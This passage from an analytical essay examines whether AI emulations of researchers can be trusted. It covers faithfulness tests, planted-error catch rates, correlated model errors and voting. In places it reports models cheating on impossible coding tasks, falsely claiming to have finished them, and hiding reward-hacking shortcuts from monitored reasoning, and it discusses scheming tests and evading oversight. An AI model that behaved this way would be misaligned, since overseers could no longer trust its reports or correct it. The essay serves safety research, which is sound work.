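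Dennett's view had changed less than his answer suggested. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still regarded chess computers as agents of a very limited kind. If he had been the judge, he might have rejected the machine's answer as out of date or accepted it as something he could have written, but nobody tested this. The experiment still shows that expert judges cannot simply stand in for the original, because a model's answers can match everything the judges know about a person and still differ from what that person now thinks.

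### The original's own inconsistency

People are not perfectly consistent, so an emulation that disagrees with something the original wrote last month may be no less faithful than the original would be today. Researchers measure how much disagreement is normal by asking people the same questions twice.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a language model predicted people's survey answers with how consistently those people answered. Each of 1,052 American adults gave a two-hour interview and answered many survey questions. The model received the interview and some of the survey answers, and predicted the rest. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the predictions matched 72.8% of people's answers to a general social survey. When the same people answered again two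 weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their earlier answers.

If people's answers vary at random around stable opinions, a perfect copy would also match about 79.5%. The simulations were 6.7 percentage points less likely than that to give the same answer as before, so the average d on these questions was at least 0.067. A judge who used only this difference would be right about 53% of the time, well inside the range that the invented test leaves open. A test with 400 answers would therefore often fail to detect an emulation as imperfect as these simulations. By the same calculation, the gap between 69% and 86% in the study of 54 people described earlier means a d of at least 0.17.

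The match rate should also be compared with a lower baseline. Giving the sample's most common answer to every question would have been right 59.3% of the time. The simulations' match rate was about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. The simulations did worse in five economic games with money at stake. Their predictions there were no closer to a person's choices than the average of everyone's choices was, though people were fairly consistent with themselves.

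An average can hide large differences on particular questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a data set built for this kind of comparison, with answers from more than 2,000 people who answered some of the questions again after two weeks. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used it to test copies built on several models and found overall accuracies between 68% and 72%. But the copies poorly predicted which people would give higher or lower answers to a particular question. On a question about accepting a vaccine that carries some risk, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the copies refused, depending on the model, whereas the figure among people is usually about 45%.

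An emulation can agree with the original more often than the original agrees with itself. Suppose the original, when reviewing a certain kind of plan, approves it 90% of the time and raises an objection 10% of the time, depending on what they happen to think of that day. Two of their reviews will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. An emulation that always approves will agree with the original 90% of the time. By the retest standard, it scores higher than a perfect copy would, but its d is 0.1. Over 50 independent reviews, it would never raise the objection that the original would almost certainly raise at least once.

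To catch this, an organiser has to compare how often each possible answer occurs, as well as how often the answers agree. This requires asking the original and the emulation some questions several times. The emulation can answer a question in any number of fresh conversations, but the original can answer it only a few times, weeks apart, so estimates of the original's own variation will remain rough.

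## Faults that the original does not notice

An original who includes a safety check in half of their answers may never object to an emulation that always leaves it out. They read one answer at a time, and any single answer without the check looks like something they could have written. The difference shows only when someone counts how often each of them includes the check.

Other faults go unnoticed because they are in parts of the work that the original doesn't check closely. An original may read two pages of argument carefully but skim the 300 lines of analysis code behind them, and few people would rerun an experiment just to decide whether they had written the report on it. Being asked whether they wrote something also draws the original's attention to style. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have relied mainly on style when it judged imitations of itself, and an original may do the same.

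A blind spot is a kind of fault that the original does not notice on review. Many blind spots are only partial, so it is useful to know the catch rate, the share of faults of a given kind that the original notices.

### Foreign faults and shared blind spots

Some of the faults that an original overlooks are ones they would never commit themselves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives an example. A research agent writes a test for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file scheming_test.py. The model under test may see the file name and learn what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it, although it takes seconds to correct. The paper calls such errors "alien mistakes" and adds that language models can recognise who wrote a text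 from subtle clues, so the same information could leak through channels that a human reviewer would not check.

In other cases the emulation shares the original's blind spot. Suppose the original never asks whether the questions in a benchmark also appeared in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's score. A colleague sends round a report with this fault. The original and the emulation both approve it for the same reasons, and the organiser records their agreement as a sign of fidelity. The original will probably make this error in their own work too, which is the subject of the next section.

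A foreign fault makes the emulation less faithful. The total variation distance between the emulation and the original is then above zero, so some judge could use the fault to tell them apart. Adding judges who look at different things, such as a colleague who reads code or a program that reruns it, can therefore help. A shared blind spot can exist even when the distance is exactly zero. Comparing the emulation with the original will not reveal it, however many judges and answers the organiser adds, so somebody has to compare the work with the facts.

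Shared blind spots also reduce the value of a second reader. Suppose a laboratory asks both the original and the emulation to read a report containing a fault of a kind that the original catches 30% of the time. If each noticed faults independently, both would miss this one with probability 0.7², or 49%. If they always notice the same faults, both will miss it 70% of the time, and the second reading adds nothing, nor would readings by a hundred more copies. Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents generally to have similar shared blind spots, since the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. They point out that human reviewers share biases as well.

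### The Rubik's Cube program

Yudkowsky warns that passing an indistinguishability test does not rule out harms that a human would fail to detect. His warning rests on a problem that he calls "X and only X" in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily run the program on many scrambled cubes, measure how often it succeeds and how many steps it takes, and train the AI on the resulting score. Now suppose the program also manipulates the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile phone signals. It still solves every cube, so its score doesn't change. The developers wanted a program that only solves the cube, but a program might do countless other things on the side. Many of these are hard to detect in the output, and no simple score covers them all.

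Yudkowsky thinks this gives careless developers an advantage, because they can start training on the score immediately, while careful developers must first solve a new problem. He finds it extremely plausible that difficulties of this sort would together add two years to a project.

An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would not hide a transmitter in a cube solver, because the programmer would not. This is a large part of what attracted Yudkowsky to Christiano's plan. Passing a test does not give the same assurance, because the test of an emulated researcher measures only whether the original takes an answer for their own.

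The argument concerns what a pass rules out and leaves open how likely the hidden side effects are. A language model fine-tuned on somebody's papers has no obvious reason to hide a transmitter in anything, but it might have learned to make results look tidier than they are, or to favour methods popular in its other training data. Christiano made a related distinction in his comments on the argument. He wrote that training that rewards X optimises a system only for X, but may produce a system that is itself pursuing Y, and the system's actions then serve both.

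Christiano, who did not expect perfect imitation, proposed two other ways around the problem. The first, which he called informed oversight, is for the overseer to be smarter than the system it oversees and to have some insight into how that system reached its output. For example, developers could train a second system to explain what the first is doing, and let the two share weights so that the explanations draw on the same internal information as the actions. The second is for developers to search for situations in which the system is especially likely to behave badly, prove that it won't behave badly, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano thought both were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. If he were convinced that one of them was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

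The original in an indistinguishability test is a poor overseer by this standard. They see the answers but not how the system produced them. They are also no smarter than a good copy of themselves, and the machine that produces the copy may be more capable than they are. An organiser could show the original the emulation's written reasoning along with each answer. This might expose side effects that are not apparent from the answer, provided nobody has trained the emulation to make its reasoning look good.

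### Training against the judge

Builders of a replica want to use the original's objections to improve it, as Turchin did and Branwen plans to do. Each round of corrections removes some of the faults that the original noticed but leaves most of the faults that the original did not notice.

Suppose an emulation starts with 100 bad habits, and the original can notice 60 of them. Enough corrections remove those 60 and leave the other 40. The emulation is much better, but the original now finds nothing wrong with it, and would find nothing wrong whether 40 bad habits remained or none. If the original had found no faults before the corrections began, that would have been good evidence that the emulation had few. Afterwards, it mainly shows that the training worked on the faults the original can see.

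Developers train AI systems on human feedback, so AI-written research is optimised for human approval more than human research is, and its remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues call this effect optimisation pressure. They are mainly concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Running code will often show whether it works, but deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a larger one is a matter of judgement, and a confident, well-written answer may win approval whether or not it is right.

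Current systems already make errors that look like success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from the spring of 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. They say people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they expect this to become harder as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

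In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano described a way to train an AI against a judge. A human, Hugh, performs a task. An AI called Arthur tries to perform it in a way that looks like Hugh's work, and another AI, Eva, guesses which of them produced each output. Arthur learns only to fool Eva and never aims at any result in the outside world. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva could recognise a catastrophe, she would attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur would learn to avoid it. This argument covers only the catastrophes that Eva can recognise, because Arthur is not penalised for the others. Yudkowsky, discussing similar schemes, argues that the judge has to be at least as smart as the imitator, and that people must have a reason to trust the judge.

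In the proposal, Hugh also tries to look like Arthur, by looking for a way of doing the task that the machine can copy. An original who did this while their emulation was being trained would make it more likely to pass, but the pass would then be evidence about the original's adapted way of working, and perhaps not about their usual one.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may also learn to seek the judge's approval. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tests for this with a method developed by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The method takes versions of a model saved at different points during reinforcement learning and trains each one further on invented documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. It then tests which of them the model tries to please. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, a model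 whose developers have published its intermediate versions, so reinforcement learning does not always produce a model that seeks its grader's approval. The 40 bad habits in the example would survive either way, because nobody corrects them.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers were interested in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that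 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

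Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Both runs were small, and no human original was judging the model, but this is a measured case of training that made faults less visible without making them less common.

Builders of an emulated researcher should keep some evidence out of training. If they correct the emulation every time the original dislikes a passage in its reasoning, the reasoning will gradually become less useful for finding faults. They could instead correct only the answers. They could also choose one reader, such as a colleague of the original, and never train on that reader's objections, so that the reader's verdicts remain informative.

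### Errors planted in papers

The faults an expert reader reports are not enough to work out how many the reader missed. Medical journals have studied this by planting errors in papers and counting how many their reviewers find.

The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) has several times tested reviewers with papers containing deliberate weaknesses. In an experiment that Fiona Godlee led and published in 1998, the journal sent out a paper with eight. Reports came back from 221 reviewers (53%), who commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition made a significant difference. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. One group did not know it was in a study, and it did not do significantly worse than the others.

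Such counts probably understate what reviewers notice. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, has said that none of the reviewers who received a paper with eight planted errors found more than five. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of those reviewers recalls calling the paper unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more on request. The reviewer had already reached the right verdict and had no reason to list more errors.

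Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment at the same journal. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into three papers that had already been accepted. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or roughly 29% to 33%. The standard deviation for the 2.58 average was 1.9, so many reviewers must have found one major error or none, and others four or more.

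In the BMJ training trial, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after training, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, finds no effect of training on the quality of reviews, although the trials' results differed and the estimate is imprecise. Haste doesn't seem to fully explain the missed errors, because reviewers in the BMJ trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript.

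An original might do better or worse than these reviewers. The original knows their own field well and has an unusual interest in the result, which should help. But the emulation's answers follow the original's habits of thought and use the original's favourite phrases, and people often read their own work less critically than a stranger's. The BMJ reviewers also varied, which is itself a reason to measure each original separately.

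Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for AI-written research. One team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a set of papers. Another team, with help from other agents, would try to find them, and the researchers would record which kinds of error were missed and how serious they were. The agent could choose errors that are hard to spot, so this experiment would probably be more informative about a system trained to please reviewers than a test with errors inserted by a journal editor would be.

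### Measuring the original's catch rate

An organiser can plant faults in an indistinguishability test too. They take 20 of the emulation's answers that other experts have already checked, put one serious fault into each, and adjust the surrounding text so that the change doesn't show. They then mix these with unaltered answers and ask the original to flag anything seriously wrong. Using only one fault per answer avoids the problem with the reviewer who stopped at three. Without the unaltered answers, an original who flagged half of everything would appear to catch half of the faults.

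Suppose the original catches 6 of the 20. The estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few faults the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If the emulation's real answers contain five faults, and the original has a 30% chance of catching each one independently, the chance that all five go unseen is:

(1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%

In the invented test, the original flagged no serious faults in the emulation's 200 answers, but the answers could still contain some. The last column below, calculated with the same formula, gives the largest number of serious faults that the original would have more than a 5% chance of missing entirely.

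| Catch rate | Chance that five faults all go unseen | Faults that could remain in the 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 53% | 23 |
| 30% | 17% | 8 |
| 54% | 2% | 3 |

If the catch rate is 30%, the absence of flags is weak evidence against five serious faults and fairly good evidence against ten. If it is 12%, even 20 serious faults could have gone unflagged.

These figures rest on the assumption that the original's chance of noticing one fault does not depend on whether they noticed another. That assumption is often wrong, because people notice some kinds of fault more readily than others. Suppose the original caught all 6 arithmetical errors among the 20 planted faults but none of the other 14, which were benchmark questions that had leaked into the training data. The overall catch rate is still 30%, but it is wrong for both kinds of fault. If the emulation's five real faults were all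 leaks, the original would probably miss all of them, and the 17% estimate would be far too low.

The organiser should therefore report a catch rate for each kind of fault, which requires many more planted faults. If there are only five of a kind and the original misses them all, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 0% to 52%. Measuring a catch rate near 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 faults of that kind. An original who tires quickly may need several sessions to read that many.

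The laboratory could give the emulation the same doctored answers, in fresh conversations and with the same instructions, to see how many of the 14 leaks the original missed are caught. If the emulation also misses all 14, it is behaving like a faithful copy, and the laboratory gains nothing by using it to check the original's work for leaks. If it catches ten, it is a less faithful copy but a useful second reader. A colleague with a different background could also read the answers, and might catch leaks that both the original and the emulation miss.

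### Kinds of fault that nobody plants

The catch rate covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. The person who designs the faults is usually another researcher in the same field, who will think of mistakes that such researchers make and know about. The list will omit mistakes that such researchers don't make, as well as any that the whole field overlooks. A catch rate of 90% on familiar faults would therefore give little reason to expect 90% on unfamiliar ones. A later section covers the separate problem of arguments too difficult for the original to follow.

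Organisers can widen the list of planted faults by adding errors that other people found in earlier versions of the emulation or in the work of other research agents. An AI agent instructed to hide errors, as Bowkis and colleagues propose, might also invent some that a human would not. Both methods bring in foreign faults, but the organiser must still recognise a fault to include it.

Some faults show up only through their consequences, such as when another team cannot repeat an experiment or a method fails on new data. Bowkis and colleagues observe that most fields rely on this kind of correction, and that science has progressed despite much poor individual judgement because later work exposed the errors. They argue that alignment research cannot rely on it in the same way. An overly optimistic safety assessment may lead developers to release a dangerous system, which could cause harm before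 anyone finds the mistake.

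## Errors that the original would also make

Even an original who read every line of an answer, including the code, would approve a wrong answer that they believed was right. The test is working properly when this happens, because the original would have made the same mistake.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models of particular players, adapted from a general model of strong amateurs. The personal models predicted a player's moves better than the general model did, including major blunders as well as the best moves. Leaving out the blunders would make a model play better chess but copy the player less accurately.

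### The inherited error rate

Suppose the original gives wrong answers to 10% of the questions in their field. If the match is complete, the emulation is also wrong 10% of the time. A pass supports only a weaker conclusion, because the probability of any event, including a wrong answer, can differ between the two by up to d. Even if the original is the best possible judge, the invented test allows a d of 0.10, so the emulation's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The test also doesn't measure the original's own error rate. An original who was wrong half the time could produce the same score of 200 out of 400.

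The original cannot supply the missing figure by grading the emulation's answers, because the original would mark shared mistakes as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this effect among language models. They took 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and scored models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because correct answers that it had missed counted as mistakes. By the same reasoning, an emulation that improved on its original could get a lower grade than one that repeated the original's errors.

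Studies of digital twins often score a copy against the person's own answers, which is a sensible way to measure fidelity but doesn't measure correctness. Zhang and Ma did this with a set of classic experiments on biases in human judgement, so a copy that avoided a bias its original had shown would have scored lower.

To measure correctness, the organiser needs questions whose answers don't depend on the original's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research agents on finished projects whose results came out after the agent's training data ends. The organiser could describe such experiments to both the emulation and the original, provided neither has seen the results, and ask what they would conclude. If the emulation got 20 out of 200 wrong, its estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 15%. The original's answers would show which of those errors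 the emulation had inherited.

### Slips and systematic errors

Some of the original's errors are slips that they would probably not repeat, such as misreading a column of figures. Others are systematic and come from something the original believes or always does, such as ignoring how many comparisons it took to find a striking result. Both kinds count towards the 10%, but only slips tend to cancel out when someone asks the same question many times.

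A guessing competition shows how large the two kinds of error can be. In three successive years, a Dutch casino chain offered €100,000 to whoever came closest to the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Many visitors guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million of these guesses and split the error in each one into three parts:

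error = μ + u + v

Here μ is a bias everyone shares, u is the individual's own bias, and v is random noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging many guesses from one person removes only v, while averaging guesses from many people also removes u but leaves μ. The individual biases had about twice the variance of the noise. After an adjustment for improvement with practice, an unlimited number of guesses from one person was worth about as much as guesses from one and a half people.

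Averaging two guesses helped more when the person made them several weeks apart. Copies that start from the same state may be more like a person who guesses twice in one sitting.

Experts may gain even less from averaging repeated answers. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging a person's own estimates improved accuracy, but not if the person had first done 12 practice trials with feedback. Practised people were more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, so there was little noise to remove. Estimating asterisks is very different from doing research, but if experienced researchers are similarly consistent, most of their remaining errors will be systematic.

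An organiser can check whether an emulation's errors are slips or systematic by asking it each question with a known answer nine times, in fresh conversations. One or two wrong answers to a question suggest slips, while nine suggest a systematic error. On questions without known answers, disagreement among the nine responses is still a useful warning, but agreement may mean only that all nine are wrong in the same way.

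### A majority of nine copies

Suppose a laboratory runs nine copies of the original and accepts the answer that most of them give. Each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and each question has one right answer and one wrong one. If all the errors are independent slips, the majority is wrong only when at least five copies slip on the same question:

P(majority wrong) = Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

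If nine copies are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. But if all the errors come from mistaken beliefs that the copies share, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

A real original will make some errors of each kind. In the middle row of the table, mistaken beliefs make every copy wrong on 5% of the questions, and slips account for the other 5%.

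| Source of the 10% error rate | One copy wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 10% | 0.1% |
| Half slips, half shared beliefs | 10% | 5.0% |
| Shared beliefs | 10% | 10% |

Voting removes nearly all of the slips but leaves the shared beliefs in place, however many copies vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that what the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Voting lowers accuracy on such questions. If the original would answer a question correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of nine copies would get it right about 27% of the time.

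Strictly speaking, the majority answer is no longer a faithful copy. In the half-and-half case, a system that never slipped would differ from the original on 5% of answers, so its d would be 0.05. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about models that imitate a group of experts. A model that reproduces the experts' mixture of answers exactly cannot do better on average than the best of them, but one that favours the most common answers can, because this works like a majority vote. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on games by chess players rated no higher than 1000 played at around 1500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

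### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers have long hoped that people who work separately will make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student, working alone, wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

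Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The others included ordinary slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a coordinate, while the shared faults were generally more obscure. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may catch most slips but leave the misconceptions in place. Something similar probably happens when a researcher checks their own work before sending it.

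The experiment used a single small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. More than one program failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing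 them. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this mistake.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

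### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

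Researchers often express such results as a number of effective votes. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their share of wrong votes varies as much as it would with this many independent voters:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Panels of people had about twice as many effective votes, so human errors on these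 questions also coincided, but less.

The correlation varies from one set of models to another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters provide only about ten effective votes. In the half-and-half case above, the correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.47, so nine copies of that original provide 1.9 effective votes and a thousand provide 2.1.

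*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of programs written by one model with more varied groups, which resembles the choice between copying one researcher and using several. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Overall, voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%.

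### Ten papers with one assumption

Researchers add up evidence from many papers. Bowkis and colleagues discuss how this can go wrong in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that a new AI system is not scheming. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each providing evidence that the new system is safe, and all relying on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Every paper may be sound given the theory, but if the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together, and anyone who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

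Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the laboratory starts with a 20% probability that the system is scheming. Each paper always clears a safe system, and wrongly clears a scheming one 10% of the time. After one favourable paper, the probability of scheming is:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

If the papers' errors are independent, ten favourable papers reduce the probability to about one in 40 billion. If all ten would make the same error, the probability stays at the 2.4% reached after the first paper.

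Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents' shared weights and training, the biases of human reviewers, and the methods and assumptions common to the research. With copies of one researcher, that person's habits would be another source. Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the connections easier to follow. The laboratory would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose the papers, and a copy of the original would probably choose as the original would.

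### A field full of one person

A researcher with a mistaken belief normally works among people who don't share it. Rivals criticise the belief, or try something the researcher considers pointless and find that it works. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory with forcing physicists to give up this belief. A thousand copies of a physicist who took the aether for granted might instead have published a great deal about its properties.

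Suppose only one of a field's 100 researchers holds a particular mistaken belief. If that person writes a paper based on it, no referee will share the belief. If 1,000 copies of that person then join the field and referee papers too, about 91% of the available referees will hold the belief, and two referees chosen at random will both hold it 83% of the time. The other 99 people will referee and write only a small share of the papers. If the copies are much cheaper than people, the laboratory may also stop hiring people who disagree.

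A faithful copy of an open-minded researcher would accept contrary evidence when it arrived, as the original would. But somebody has to look for that evidence, and a person who is sure of something has little reason to spend months testing it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites research on how members of groups that adapt together can become too alike and all settle on the same locally successful approach.

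The argument that a laboratory does no worse by asking a faithful copy than by asking the original holds for one copy answering one question. It does not hold when many copies of one person replace a group of different people. Suppose nine researchers are each wrong 15% of the time, independently. A majority of them is wrong about 0.6% of the time. The laboratory replaces them with nine copies of a better researcher, who is wrong only 10% of the time, half through independent slips and half through mistaken beliefs that all the copies share. Each copy is more accurate than any of the original nine researchers, but the majority is now wrong 5% of the time.

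Real researchers' errors are not independent, as the students' programs show. If shared beliefs made all nine people wrong on the same 2% of questions, and each person's total error rate were still 15%, their majority would be wrong about 2.3% of the time, still less than half the rate for the nine copies. The advantage would disappear if people's shared errors were common enough, so a laboratory should measure them before deciding.

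### Copies of several people

One response is to copy a varied group of researchers. Faithful emulations of nine different people would keep those people's different beliefs, and could correct one another much as the originals do. In the guessing competition, adding a second person helped more than any number of further guesses from the first. If research is at all similar, a laboratory that can afford a thousand copies of one researcher should spend some of that money copying other people.

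This restores only as much independence as the originals have. Nine former students of one professor may share many of the professor's mistakes. The emulations may also be more alike than their originals, because builders will probably make them all from the same language model. Where an emulation fails to match its person, the model may fill the gap with the same mistake in all nine. The digital twins suggest how this could happen, since they refused a risky vaccine far less often than people did. Each original would judge only their own copy, so all nine emulations could pass while sharing errors that their originals don't.

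An organiser can look for shared mistakes by asking all the originals and all the emulations the same questions with known answers. If two emulations make the same mistakes much more often than their originals do, the underlying model is a likely cause, and building some emulations on a different model may help. Tieman and Markou offer some guidance on choosing the models. They estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how much the patterns in one model's writing help to compress another's. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the models' text meant had almost no effect on this agreement.

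The laboratory also has to decide how to combine the answers. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do, and they advise using examples with trusted answers to choose the method before applying it to new ones.

A builder could also train a single model on the work of many researchers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) reports an experiment in which each of 100 artificial experts knew only 20% of a set of facts, and a model trained on all of them answered more than 80% of queries correctly. The experimenters had made the experts' errors independent, which nobody can arrange with real researchers. A model trained on many researchers would also not be a copy of any one of them, so there would be no original to judge it.

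## Work beyond the original's competence

The questions so far have been ones the original can answer, rightly or wrongly. But a laboratory that builds an emulated researcher usually most wants it to solve problems that nobody, including the original, has solved yet.

The value of a pass on such a problem depends on what the original could do with the problem. Suppose a laboratory has three jobs for the emulation. The first is to reanalyse the raw data from an old experiment, which the original could do in three weeks. The second is to find a prompt that makes a supposedly honest language model lie. There are far too many possible prompts for the original to search, but the original could test one that somebody suggested. The third is to say whether a training method that keeps today's models honest will still work on a much more capable one. The original doesn't know, and couldn't tell whether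 anyone else's answer was right.

### Problems the original could solve with enough time

For the data reanalysis, "indistinguishable" has its ordinary meaning, which is that the emulation's report looks like the one the original would have written. The original could check whether the report is right by doing the three weeks of work. But an original with 400 answers to label won't do that for each one, so the test will mostly contain questions with short answers.

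A large difference in longer work may not show in short answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and additional computing time for each question. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

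Both authors noted that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. If a test had covered only first approaches, they might well have labelled the agent's answers "mine". The differences appeared over the following days. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human authors later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It left more than half of its credit unspent on both projects.

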